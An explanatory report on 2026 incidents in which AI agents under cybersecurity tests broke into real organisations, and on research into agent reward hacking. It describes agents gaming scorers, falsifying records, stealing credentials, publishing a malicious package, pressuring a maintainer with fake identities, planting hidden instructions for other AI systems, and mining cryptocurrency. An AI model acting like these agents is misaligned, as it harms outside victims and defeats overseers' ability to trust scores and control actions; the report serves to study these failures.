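Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did. Hugging Face uses language models to sort its security alerts, and a combination of signals pointed to a compromise. The agents had spread through Hugging Face's clusters over a weekend. One of the company's later changes ensures that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

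Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands, so the staff used GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own machines. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it could tell that autonomous agents were responsible but not which model had powered them.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, asking whether the attack had affected its data. It had not yet connected the attack with its own agents. On 19 July a security tool flagged unusual activity around the package service, and OpenAI began to stop its ExploitGym runs within six hours. On 20 July its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. *Now we have a timeline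 of the OpenAI accidental attack*, by the software developer Willison (2026), recounts that this was when OpenAI realised the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the internal research model.

OpenAI connected its agents with the attack nine days after they first entered Hugging Face's production systems and twelve days after they got back onto the internet. By then Hugging Face had shut them out. OpenAI estimates, with the benefit of hindsight, that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But an alert helps only if somebody acts on it, and on 27 June OpenAI's staff had investigated an alert, linked it to ExploitGym and let the run continue.

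### What the agents were looking for

Hugging Face and OpenAI both concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions, and the five datasets the agents accessed are consistent with this. METR, however, thinks the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, based on what the agents wrote in their reasoning and on the board.

The agents already had a way to produce the flags. Within an hour of the board's first message, one agent suggested how the benchmark generated them, and another later confirmed the method by checking it against a real flag. Any agent on the board could then have worked out the flag for its own task and submitted it.

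The agents held back because they expected the scorer to also read their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flag. They concluded this from the published paper on ExploitGym. The task instructions warned that an agent would fail if it used anything but the assigned vulnerability. The agents called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its flag in a way the task didn't allow, since they thought the scorer would notice. Some agents also falsified parts of their own records, though METR found only small-scale tests of this.

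OpenAI's version of the scorer did not review transcripts, so according to METR the agents could have achieved a perfect score by submitting the flags they had worked out. The agents did not know this, so they looked for records of other ExploitGym runs that might show what the scorer accepted, and thought Hugging Face might have some.

More agents joined the attack during one hour on the morning of 11 July than in any other hour. METR used AI tools to examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in that hour. An agent could have more than one reason for joining.

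| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code or direct access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of past runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both of the two most common reasons, since 97 had one and 89 had the other. When limited to one main motive per agent, METR's tools labeled about 60 agents with the scorer and about 30 with solutions or past runs. METR did not have time to check these labels closely, and it warns that the two motives were often hard to separate. For instance, a record of a past run might contain a solution and also show how the scorer had treated it.

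Many agents were already confident that their task was impossible, which is better evidence for METR's reading. If they were right, there was no genuine solution to steal, but learning how to fool the scorer could still help them. OpenAI's report also contains evidence for this reading, since it describes agents that tried to convince the automated scorer that they had not cheated. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which form of cheating mattered more.

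Later evidence from outside the two companies is consistent with either account. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an investigation based on public traces of the attack, found that agents searched Hugging Face's internal Slack messages for information on their evaluation.

Many agents did not have a clear idea of how the attack would help. The agent that first ran a command on Hugging Face's machines hoped to find logs from earlier attempts at its task. It reasoned that the logs "could have novel exploration" even if all those attempts had failed. The coordinator with the large budget hoped that Hugging Face hosted the programs the agents had to attack, which would let them substitute easier ones. METR could not determine whether there was any good reason to believe this, and the agents assigned to look for a connection found none.

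### Why this still counts as reward hacking

ExploitGym is supposed to measure whether an agent can exploit a given vulnerability. An agent could pass without demonstrating that ability by copying a solution or by getting the scorer to accept a flag obtained another way. The attack therefore fits the definition of reward hacking whichever of these the agents were attempting.

"Attempted reward hacking" is a more accurate term for what the agents did. METR did not see them find a general way around the scorer, and many of the most active ones stopped before they could use what they had learned. METR also did not carefully examine the agents' final submissions. OpenAI's agents may therefore have broken into Hugging Face without raising their scores.

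The agents' mistake about the scorer helps explain why they went so far, though it does not change their aim. Suppose an agent has a correct flag but thinks there is a 95 percent chance that a check will reject it. On an impossible task, where honest work would score zero, submitting the flag has an expected score of 0.05. If the agent could learn enough about the check to halve the chance of rejection, the expected score would rise to about 0.53, so information about the scorer would be very valuable even to an agent that already had the flag. In July, these agents kept cheating despite the threat of a check and put their effort into finding a way past it.

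The agents that gave up their own chances for the group are harder to fit into this explanation, because an agent that deliberately fails its task isn't maximising its own score. Some of these agents thought they had little left to lose. One had a large budget but considered itself poisoned. It reasoned that its "own utility" was "maybe already near zero", and agreed to end its run early for an experiment. But METR also found many agents that shared discoveries with no clear benefit to their own tasks and wrote that they wanted to help their peers.

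Reward hacking therefore explains what the group was trying to achieve better than it explains why each agent joined. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents when it gave them a tool for doing so, and it believes this habit carried over to the improvised message board. An agent working alone to raise its score might still have attacked Hugging Face, but without 700 participants or a shared store of stolen credentials. The incident supports the view that test gaming can lead to a serious intrusion, but it is weaker evidence that the intrusion would have been this large without the message board.

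### The limits of the METR and Redwood investigation

Most of what the public knows about the agents' motives comes from three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR took no payment for the work but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions for the investigation, which did not cover how the behaviour developed in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators did not verify OpenAI's report, so the figures for the extent of the break-in are based on what OpenAI and Hugging Face have published.

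On their second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which they estimated covered only a minority of the attack. OpenAI then supplied a larger set, bringing the total to about 1,300. METR traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages from the board to agents in the new set, and concluded that it had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board during the attack.

OpenAI assembled the larger set by searching for agents that had used the main board. The set is useful for studying how those agents behaved, but not for estimating how often agents misbehave in general, because it leaves out the many agents that never found the board, including any that decided their task was impossible and stopped. METR's figures therefore do not measure how likely either model is to attack an outside company.

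The investigators could not have read all the transcripts in six days because many ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. They delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and checked what they could. The AI analysts made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. The AI analysts also tended to accept the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, which may have made the conduct look more innocent or the teamwork more impressive than it was. METR found no case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying in the analysis, but could not rule that out.

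The investigators had no access to the internal research model, which OpenAI had taken out of use, so they could not rerun the same situation with one condition changed, such as having no message board or a clear statement that nobody would read the transcript. They could describe the reasons the agents wrote down, but could not test which of those reasons had caused the attack.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information before publication, and it withheld some details of how the model was trained and used. METR says the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions except where it notes otherwise. METR also acknowledges that it depends on AI companies to give investigators access, and that it knew while writing that its report might discourage them from doing so again. It says this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but that it stands by its findings.

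## Were the other escapes from tests also reward hacking?

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to pass tests without doing the work that the tests were supposed to measure. Other agents have also reached outside systems during tests, but they may not have had the same aim. One way to tell is to ask whether an agent's action, if it had worked as intended, would have let the agent pass without doing the task. If so, the action fits the definition of reward hacking. If the agent would still have done the task, but in a forbidden place or by forbidden means, it crossed a boundary without gaming the score.

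The OpenAI agent with the spreadsheet, for example, could have completed the spreadsheet honestly once it had the missing files. Its attack on the package service therefore crossed a boundary but was not reward hacking.

### An early case that fits

In September 2024, OpenAI published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for o1-preview. The card describes a capture-the-flag exercise in which the target had failed to start. The agent searched the network and found that a configuration mistake gave it control over the computer hosting the exercise. After trying and failing to repair the target, it started a new copy in a way that revealed the flag.

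The exercise was meant to test whether the model could exploit a weakness in the target. The agent got the flag without doing so, which is reward hacking. OpenAI considered the behaviour benign and compared it to a system administrator's ordinary troubleshooting. But OpenAI also saw elements of instrumental convergence, because the agent, given an impossible goal, gathered more access and used it in an unexpected way. The incident happened 22 months before the attack on Hugging Face and affected nobody outside OpenAI.

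### Four incidents at Anthropic

The incidents at Anthropic were more harmful because the agents broke into real organisations' systems, but most of them fit the definition of reward hacking less well. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. It reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, about one in 23,500, the model gained unauthorised access to real systems. The six runs made up three incidents, each involving a different model and victim.

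All three incidents took place in test environments from Irregular, an outside company that builds cybersecurity evaluations. According to the prompts, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open, so the agents could reach the internet without breaking through any barrier. The prompts set no limits on where the agents could look for the flag.

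Anthropic considered the attack on the real company that shared the fictional target's name to have had the most serious effects. Anthropic later found that in the most aggressive of the four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions against the fictional company before it discovered the real one. It then downloaded the email addresses of all the real company's users, collected chat histories and deleted a user's account. The flag was the name of a user of the fictional company's chat application. The exercise required the agent to break into that application to read the name, and attacking the real company's application did not let it avoid that work.

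Claude Mythos 5 affected more outsiders. In its exercise, the agent found a document telling a fictional company's employees to install a Python package that did not exist. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and waited for the company's machines to install it. Getting a PyPI account took most of the run, and at one point the agent looked for money to pay for a phone number it needed to register an email address. The package was online for less than an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that check new packages for malware. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and the agent used them to get into the company's live database.

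Whether Mythos 5 was reward hacking depends on what the exercise's designers intended. Anthropic finds it plausible, but isn't sure, that the intended solution was to publish the package. If so, the same plan would have been legitimate on a simulated registry; otherwise, the agent was trying to reach the flag by an unintended route. Either way, the designers probably didn't want it to look for money or use a stranger's credentials.

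The test environment automatically shut down an unreleased research model's target machine after 24 hours, partway through the exercise. With no target left, the agent scanned roughly 9,000 others on the internet. It tried to enter several systems and got into one company's, where it downloaded files and installed a remote-control script. It later recognised that the company was real and stopped.

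This run comes closer to reward hacking. The agent thought that the neighbouring machines were targets for other competitors and that one of them might hold the flag. Taking that flag would have let it score without breaking into its own target. According to Anthropic, the agent also reasoned that using some exposed cloud infrastructure was defensible because otherwise it would have no flag. But it had concluded that the other machines were part of the exercise, so the run only partly fits the definition of reward hacking.

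Anthropic's first search missed the fourth incident, which dates from January 2026. The company found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own target by causing an address conflict on the network. It recognised that the task was impossible and tried to end the run, but a configuration mistake stopped the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times, but between attempts it found a machine belonging to a third party, gained administrator access, collected more credentials and read one person's private information. The run ended only when the agent used up its budget.

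Carelessness and having no working way to quit explain more of this incident than reward hacking does. The early Opus 4.6 tried eight times to quit the exercise, which an agent determined to get a high score would not have done. It did keep looking for the flag while it was stuck, and it almost never considered that the machines might belong to outsiders.

Nearly all the public evidence on these four incidents comes from Anthropic. The company has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially lasting eight weeks, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR had not published its findings by early December 2026. In October, it published a separate review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they worked only from Anthropic's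 internal risk report and did not investigate the incidents.

### When the evaluator provides internet access

The incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a better fit. AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks, which it uses to test whether agents can break in and find protected data. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in ten of the 122 runs took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

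AISI had provided internet access so the agents could download tools. One agent got around some of the restrictions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the unusual traffic alerted AISI's security team. The team stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and created several fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent messages and files to real people and planted hidden instructions for other AI systems to follow. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent tried to make its earlier activity look harmless. The attack failed, but AISI says that in several cases it came close to succeeding, and that stopping it depended on people being vigilant.

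The exercise was meant to measure whether an agent could find its way through a simulated network. Tricking a volunteer with no connection to that network was a way to avoid the intended problem, so "attempted reward hacking" is a reasonable description. Schneier, in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), calls it "genie behavior", after a genie that grants a wish in a way the person never wanted.

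The agents' motives also fit reward hacking. AISI concluded that they acted to complete the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later thought, in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, that a drive to complete tasks was the most likely motive for the agent's biased reasoning, though they called this difficult to analyse. The main reason for doubt is that Mythos 5 often described the maintainer as a simulated part of the exercise. If it believed this, its conduct was closer to an attack on the wrong target than to reward hacking.

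Some of the agents also had reason to think that honest work would fail, because a mistake in the prompt made the exercise appear unsolvable within the rules in a number of runs. This can't be the whole explanation, since agents also took unsanctioned actions in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

### Meta and Alibaba

Other companies' models have been involved in similar incidents. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) groups its own case with those at OpenAI and Anthropic and one at Meta. For the Meta case, it cites a Reuters story of 5 August, which relayed a report by The Information that one of Meta's models had hacked another company during testing. AISI says all these systems were instructed only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. These accounts identify the Meta model's task and the kind of victim, but to decide whether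 the model was reward hacking, we would also need to know what it was trying to gain from the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite incidents involving Google's models and several disclosures about OpenAI's.

A case at Alibaba shows that an agent can misuse computers without any apparent benefit to its score. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the incident, which happened during the training of ROME, an agent for programming and other computer tasks. Alibaba's firewall reported a series of security violations. The researchers first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside intruder, but the alerts coincided with periods when the agent was using tools and running code. The agent had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer and diverted processors from training to mining cryptocurrency.

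None of ROME's task instructions included this. The team interpreted it as a side effect of reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries many actions and training strengthens those that lead to reward. Mining cryptocurrency does not help an agent write a program, although extra computing power can be useful for many goals, as the theory of instrumental convergence suggests. The published account doesn't show that mining raised the agent's reward, so there is little basis for calling it reward hacking. The main harm was to Alibaba, which lost computing capacity and faced higher bills.

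### Operational failure or misalignment?

In its July report, Anthropic argued that its incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools. On this view, people set up the tests badly, and the models did roughly the tasks they were given.

This argument is worth taking seriously. The models were assigned to break into computers, and designers often add realistic details, so a target that looks real may still be part of the exercise. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, so they had reason to think anything they could reach was simulated. The company found no sign that the models were pursuing their own goals or deliberately trying to escape. It also noted that the newest of the three models stopped once it recognised that its target was real.

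The main reply is that a well-behaved agent would have stopped in every case. Opus 4.7 did not stop in any of its four runs. Anthropic also acknowledged in July that Mythos 5 went to such lengths to publish its package that a human participant would probably have realized this was no longer just an exercise.

By September, Anthropic had largely accepted this reply. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what the models said. It now attributed their behaviour to two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, or interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, or pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic still regarded the configuration error as the immediate cause, but thought the error had exposed a second failure in the models.

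The research model's decision to stop may have been lucky. Anthropic reran the model from the point where it had recognised the real company, allowing up to ten further actions each time, and it backed off in only 5.5 percent of the reruns. However, a model with a small chance of stopping at each step could still stop eventually.

Other reruns support both sides. After finding the real company, Opus 4.7 went on to interact with the company's system in about 69 percent of reruns. When the researchers added a notice from the company saying access was not permitted, the figure fell to about 23 percent, and nearly all of the remaining interaction was reading. A direct note from the operator prohibiting access reduced the figure to zero. One clear sentence might therefore have prevented the most damaging incident, which supports the operational explanation. But without such prompting, the model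 questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5 percent of reruns. When Anthropic asked who had authorised the attack, the model admitted every time that it had no permission.

The research model also quit when told it could do so without penalty. Anthropic changed the model's instructions to say that it could end a broken task if it gave a valid reason. In every rerun, it abandoned the exercise within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. This suggests that much of the later attack was avoidable, and that the model was not pursuing the flag unconditionally.

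Mythos 5 was harder to stop. Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the AISI incident with simulated tools. They edited the agent's notes to include extensive evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, and added an instruction not to attack. The agent still attacked in three of 25 runs, though the instruction might have had more effect in the prompt, where an operator would usually put it.

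The operational explanation is weaker for AISI's incident because AISI had deliberately opened the internet connection. But AISI made mistakes too. Besides the faulty prompts, it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it was unclear whether models with alignment training needed such instructions.

Anthropic's incidents required both a badly configured test and an agent that kept going. Anthropic believes properly isolating the test environments would have prevented them, and an agent that stopped at the first sign of a real company would have prevented most of the harm. Developers therefore have reason to fix both the tests and the agents. In October, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected, and it was also investigating why its own agents had misbehaved.

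### The cases compared

An agent can be reckless without gaming its score, so neither explanation is enough to show whether it was reward hacking. The table compares the cases on the same questions. The last column is a judgement based on the public accounts, and several entries could change if investigators publish more.

| Case | What the agent had to do | Barrier | Who was affected | Was it reward hacking? |
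|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, 2024 | Capture a flag from a target that had not started | Left open by mistake | OpenAI | Yes |
| ROME, during training | Complete programming and other computer tasks | Agent made an unauthorised outside connection | Alibaba | No evidence that it was |
| Early Opus 4.6 | Capture a flag from a target it had accidentally cut off | Left open by mistake | A third party, including one person's private data | Probably not; it tried to quit eight times |
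| Opus 4.7 | Find a user's name in a fictional company's application | Left open by mistake | A real company and its users | No; it attacked the wrong target |
| Mythos 5's malicious package | Capture a flag from a fictional company | Left open by mistake | 15 systems, and one security company's database | Unclear; the plan may have been the intended solution |
| Anthropic's research model | Capture a flag from a target that shut down partway through | Left open by mistake | One company | Partly; it looked for the flag on other competitors' supposed machines |
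| AISI's exercise | Find protected data in a simulated network | Internet access given deliberately | An open-source maintainer and other GitHub users | Probably, as an attempt |
| Meta | Complete a cybersecurity evaluation | Not established | Another company | Not established |

Only the o1-preview case is clearly reward hacking, and it had the mildest consequences. Of the cases that reached outsiders, AISI's is the best candidate for reward hacking. The others show that an agent in a test can cause a real security incident without trying to game its score.

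In more of the cases, the agent was stuck. The o1-preview agent and Anthropic's research model had no working target, the early Opus 4.6 had cut itself off from its target, and Opus 4.7 had spent most of its run failing to find the flag. Some of AISI's agents thought that no permitted solution existed. Mythos 5's malicious package is an exception, because the agent chose that plan within the first 70 of nearly 1,900 actions. This pattern is consistent with agents becoming more dangerous when honest work fails, but these cases can't show how often a stuck agent simply stops, because an agent that reports a broken test and ends its run causes no incident to disclose.

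### Why the incidents do not give a rate

Anthropic's figure of one break-in to a real system per 23,500 runs depends heavily on which runs the company counted. It counted 141,006 runs in which Claude could have had internet access. Many of these may have offered no reason to look for an outside target, or no vulnerable system within reach. Suppose only 600 of them combined a working connection with an exercise the agent could not complete. The six break-ins would then be 1 percent of those runs, more than 200 times the original rate.

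The count also changed when Anthropic, after finding the fourth incident, widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including training tasks and evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. An automated first stage selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents, now covering seven runs, and no others of similar severity. Seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million, nearly 3,000 times lower than the July figure. The rate fell because the larger search included many more transcripts in which a break-in was unlikely or impossible, not because the agents had become safer.

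AISI's figures have the opposite problem. Unsanctioned actions occurred in 8 percent of all its runs and in 21 percent of those with Mythos 5, but the exercise was difficult, the agents had open internet access and AISI had turned off the developers' filters against misuse. The runs also influenced one another, because one agent left public messages for others attempting the same challenge, along with accounts and materials that later agents found and used. Several of the ten runs with unsanctioned actions may therefore stem from what one agent did. The five models other than Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took no such actions, but they had only 44 runs between them. If each run had an independent 5 percent chance of misbehavior, 44 runs would still show none about one time in ten.

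Whether an incident becomes public also depends on whether anyone looks for it. The two victims that Anthropic managed to contact in July had not noticed the intrusions, and Anthropic began its search only because OpenAI had disclosed an incident. AISI searched its older transcripts after its own incident, and had scanned around 40,000 for similar behaviour by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. A developer that never searches its records could have had incidents and still report none.

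To estimate how likely agents are to attack outsiders, researchers would need to count every run in which an agent had a reason and an opportunity to do so, including those in which it didn't. They would also need separate counts for different kinds of work, because an agent told to hack a computer is in an unusual position. Most of the public incidents come from cybersecurity tests without the usual filters, so the risk in ordinary use could be lower than they suggest. More break-ins may also have happened than are publicly known, since the attack by the early version of Opus 4.6 went unnoticed for seven months.

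## Does the behaviour grow with the length and difficulty of the task?

Many of the agents behind the 2026 incidents had been running for hours on tasks they were failing. Agents that succeed early stop, so long runs tend to be failing runs. It is therefore hard to tell whether agents cheat more because they have worked longer, because the task is harder, or because the task is impossible to do honestly. Developers also launch many agents at once, which increases the total number of rare events even if no single agent becomes more likely to cheat.

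In experiments, agents cheat more on longer and harder tasks, and the incident data suggest that tasks without an honest solution are a major factor. There is much less evidence that length or difficulty leads agents to attack outside systems, and almost all of it comes from OpenAI.

### How rare events add up

Suppose that at every step an agent has the same small chance *p* of crossing a boundary. The chance that it does so at least once in *n* steps is

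1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p*, the chance of a crossing at each step, is 0.01 percent, a run of 100 steps has about a 1 percent chance of at least one crossing, and a run of 5,000 steps has about a 39 percent chance. The longer run is far riskier even though the agent is no more likely to misbehave at step 5,000 than at step 1.

Many short runs add up in the same way. A developer who launches 10,000 runs of 100 steps, or a million steps in total, should expect about 100 crossings. Dividing the same million steps into 200 runs of 5,000 would also produce about 100 crossings, spread over about 79 of the runs. If the chance per step were constant, the expected number of crossings would depend only on the total number of steps, regardless of the length of each run.

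The calculation fails if the behaviour clusters on certain tasks. If one task in 100 is impossible, agents on that task might have a 1 percent chance of crossing a boundary at each step, while agents on all other tasks never cross one. The average chance per step across all tasks would still be 0.01 percent, but the share of runs with a crossing would be very different.

| | Runs of 100 steps | Runs of 5,000 steps |
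|---|---|---|
| Every task carries the same risk | 1.0% | 39% |
| Only one task in 100 carries any risk | 0.6% | 1.0% |

In the clustered case, making runs fifty times longer has little effect, because almost every agent with an impossible task crosses a boundary within a few hundred steps and agents with possible tasks never do. Removing the impossible tasks would prevent every crossing, while shortening the runs to 100 steps would prevent crossings in only about a third of the runs that would otherwise have one.

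The risk per step may also change during a run. An agent has little reason to cheat while it still has honest ideas to try. Its risk could, for example, be zero for the first 1,000 steps and 0.01 percent per step after that. A run of 5,000 steps would then have a 33 percent chance of a crossing, but a developer who tested the agent in 10,000 runs of 100 steps would see no crossings and might wrongly conclude that it was safe. Short tests can be used to estimate the risk of long runs only if the risk per step stays roughly the same.

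### Longer tasks

The clearest evidence on task size comes from Zhao and colleagues, who define the reward-hacking gap as an agent's pass rate on visible tests minus its pass rate on hidden ones. They measured the size of each of their 30 tasks by the length of a reference program that passes all the tests. The tasks range from a parser for a simple data format, at about 1,500 lines of code, to an operating-system kernel, at about 110,000 lines.

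The largest gap in any run was 21 percentage points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among tasks over 25,000 lines. A 100-point gap means that a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. The average gap also grew with size, and the 90th percentile, the gap that only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code. However, size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so some large tasks produced small gaps.

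The long tasks also had far fewer visible tests per line of code. They averaged 54 tests for about 45,600 lines, or roughly one per thousand lines, while the short tasks averaged 53 tests for about 5,100 lines, or roughly ten per thousand. An agent working on a long task can therefore leave much more of the program unfinished before a visible test fails, even if it is no more inclined to cheat.

To check whether better tests would close the gap, Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined several features, as the hidden tests did. On a database task the gap fell from 35 points to 9, but on a C compiler task it grew by 25 points. Thin testing therefore explains some of the gap, and some of the rest probably comes from agents finding large programs difficult to build. The team inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Most of the failures came from features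 that did not work together, so the result is better evidence of how far a test score can mislead on a large task than of how often agents set out to game it.

Extra rounds of revision on the same task did not reliably shrink the gap, and in several set-ups they widened it. Part of the reason is that the software managing the revisions keeps the program with the highest score on the visible tests. A longer search produces more candidates, and this selection rule favours any that cheat. During one run on the compiler task, the agent wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. It also produced the program that had memorised the test inputs, which passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The software kept the second program.

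Thaman measured length as the number of linked tasks an agent had to finish in order, each using the results of the one before. Thirteen models attempted chains of one to seven tasks. Cheating was uncommon in chains of one or two tasks, rose moderately as chains grew to four, jumped at five, and then levelled off or fell slightly.

If agents had a constant chance of cheating at each step, cheating would have risen steadily and been more common at seven tasks than at five. Thaman attributes the jump to the content of the fifth task. In the first four, agents can check their own work, for example by counting records. The fifth is the first task scored on data the agent cannot see. On this explanation, agents cheated more once the chain was long enough to include the fifth task because they could no longer tell whether honest work would pass.

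This pattern is based on few trials. Each model attempted five chains of each length, so there were 65 chains per length across all the models. The average cheating rate at length five was 8.1 percent, or about five chains. The jump appeared in all four kinds of work that Thaman tested, so chance is a less likely explanation, but the curve could still look noticeably different if a few chains had turned out differently.

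### Harder tasks

Thaman also varied difficulty more directly by making a standard and a hard version of each task. The hard versions had two to ten times as much data or complexity, tighter limits on time and memory, and more hidden checks, but the available shortcuts were the same. All 13 models cheated more often on the hard versions. OpenAI's o3 rose from 11.8 to 19.6 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which never cheated on the standard tasks, reached 1.8 percent. With each model weighted equally, the average rate doubled from 4.6 to 9.2 percent.

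However, the hard versions also took longer. The median successful honest run needed 12 tool calls on a standard task and 23 on a hard one. The average cheating rate roughly doubled too, as it would if agents had a constant chance of cheating on each call. The experiment shows that agents cheat more when honest work is more demanding, but it can't show whether they do so because of the difficulty itself or because they have more chances to cheat.

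Comparing chains of the same length gives some evidence that agents cheat more when tasks are harder. Thaman built a second set of chains from very simple tasks, such as checking dates or counting functions in a program. In chains of five tasks, agents cheated in 2.3 percent of the simple chains and 8.1 percent of the demanding ones. The number of tasks can't explain this difference, but each demanding task probably took more steps, and the two sets may not have offered equally tempting shortcuts.

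Those runs lasted at most 15 minutes. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied agents with time limits of two to ten hours. Their 20 tasks include rebuilding Kubernetes, a large system for managing software across many machines, in another programming language. They estimate that a human expert would need 40 to 400 hours for each task. Thirteen combinations of model and agent software attempted every task five times, for a total of 1,300 runs. No combination passed more than 30 percent of its runs.

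A language model reviewed the record of each run and rated how suspicious it looked, from 0 to 1. The team counted a rating of 0.3 or more as an attempt to cheat, and 0.85 or more as a submitted cheat, meaning that the agent had submitted work containing a deliberate way round the scorer. By these standards, agents attempted to cheat in 179 runs (13.8 percent) and submitted a cheat in 132 (10.2 percent). Attempts occurred on 15 of the 20 tasks.

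None of the 132 submitted cheats earned any reward. The team had earlier used other agents to look for weaknesses in the tasks and added checks to block the ones they found. This suggests that careful preparation can keep cheats from earning reward even in very long runs, though it did not stop agents from trying. The rates are lower bounds, because the reviewers could only count cheats that left a trace. An undetected cheat that fooled the scorer would look like a legitimate success.

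Every task had a human-written solution that passed, so these agents cheated on work that was extremely hard but possible. But difficulty did not always lead to cheating. Desai and colleagues classified 526 failed runs on ten of the tasks and found reward hacking in 81. Two tasks, a C compiler and a tool for editing Java programs, accounted for 44 of those 81 runs. On a task matching biological networks, agents failed 61 times and ran out of time in 29 of those runs, but the reviewers found no reward hacking. Cheating was concentrated on tasks that asked agents to reproduce an existing program, where there was more to copy or imitate.

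Cheating attempts also used between 5 and 45 percent as much text as honest attempts at the same task. An agent facing many hours of work that will probably fail may therefore have a much quicker alternative. Since every task in the study was long, the results cannot show whether the same agents would have cheated less on short ones.

### When agents turn to cheating

If failure pushes agents towards cheating, they should usually try honest work first. The runs Desai and colleagues describe fit this order, but the turning point varied widely. One agent decided after about 25 steps that it couldn't feasibly rebuild Kubernetes and started planning a way round the tests. An agent writing a C compiler gave up on part of the job at around step 513. A third did substantial honest work on another programming task and was planning its cheat at step 1,505.

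*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) examined the timing more systematically. People reviewed 456 runs from three sets of agent tests, marked each attempt to cheat, and recorded how far through the run it occurred. They found reward hacking in 314 runs. The median first attempt came 60 percent of the way through a run, and the median first success came at 76 percent. Agents often explored possible ways to cheat before then, but they usually did legitimate work before using one.

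The figure of 314 out of 456 runs, or 69 percent, comes from a selected sample, so it is not an estimate of how often agents cheat. The team chose the 456 runs from more than 31,000 that were publicly available, keeping only runs with complete records and including some in which evaluators had deliberately encouraged agents to cheat. If none of the other runs involved cheating, the overall rate would be about 1 percent. The true rate could be much higher, but we can't determine it from the selected runs.

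The timing is also limited evidence that pressure grows during a run. If agents were equally likely to start cheating at any moment, the median first attempt would come about halfway through a run, which is not far from 60 percent. A successful cheat can also end a run, because the agent then has something to submit, so the cheat looks late even if the agent turned to it quickly. To show that pressure builds, researchers would have to compare agents still working at the same step and measure how many begin to cheat in the next stretch of the run.

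### Tasks with no honest solution

Thaman describes *ImpossibleBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Zhong and colleagues, as a set of single-step coding tasks with tests designed so that no honest program can pass them. A model can therefore pass only by cheating. Because the tasks are short, a high pass rate could not be the result of a long run.

Agents can cheat frequently even on short tasks. In Ozer and Nti's experiment with contradictory tests, GPT-5.6 Sol had a cheating rate of 86 percent, far above any rate in Thaman's study or in the day's work that Desai and colleagues set their agents, although the models and instructions differed. Impossible tasks do not always lead to cheating, since two Claude models in the same experiment never cheated.

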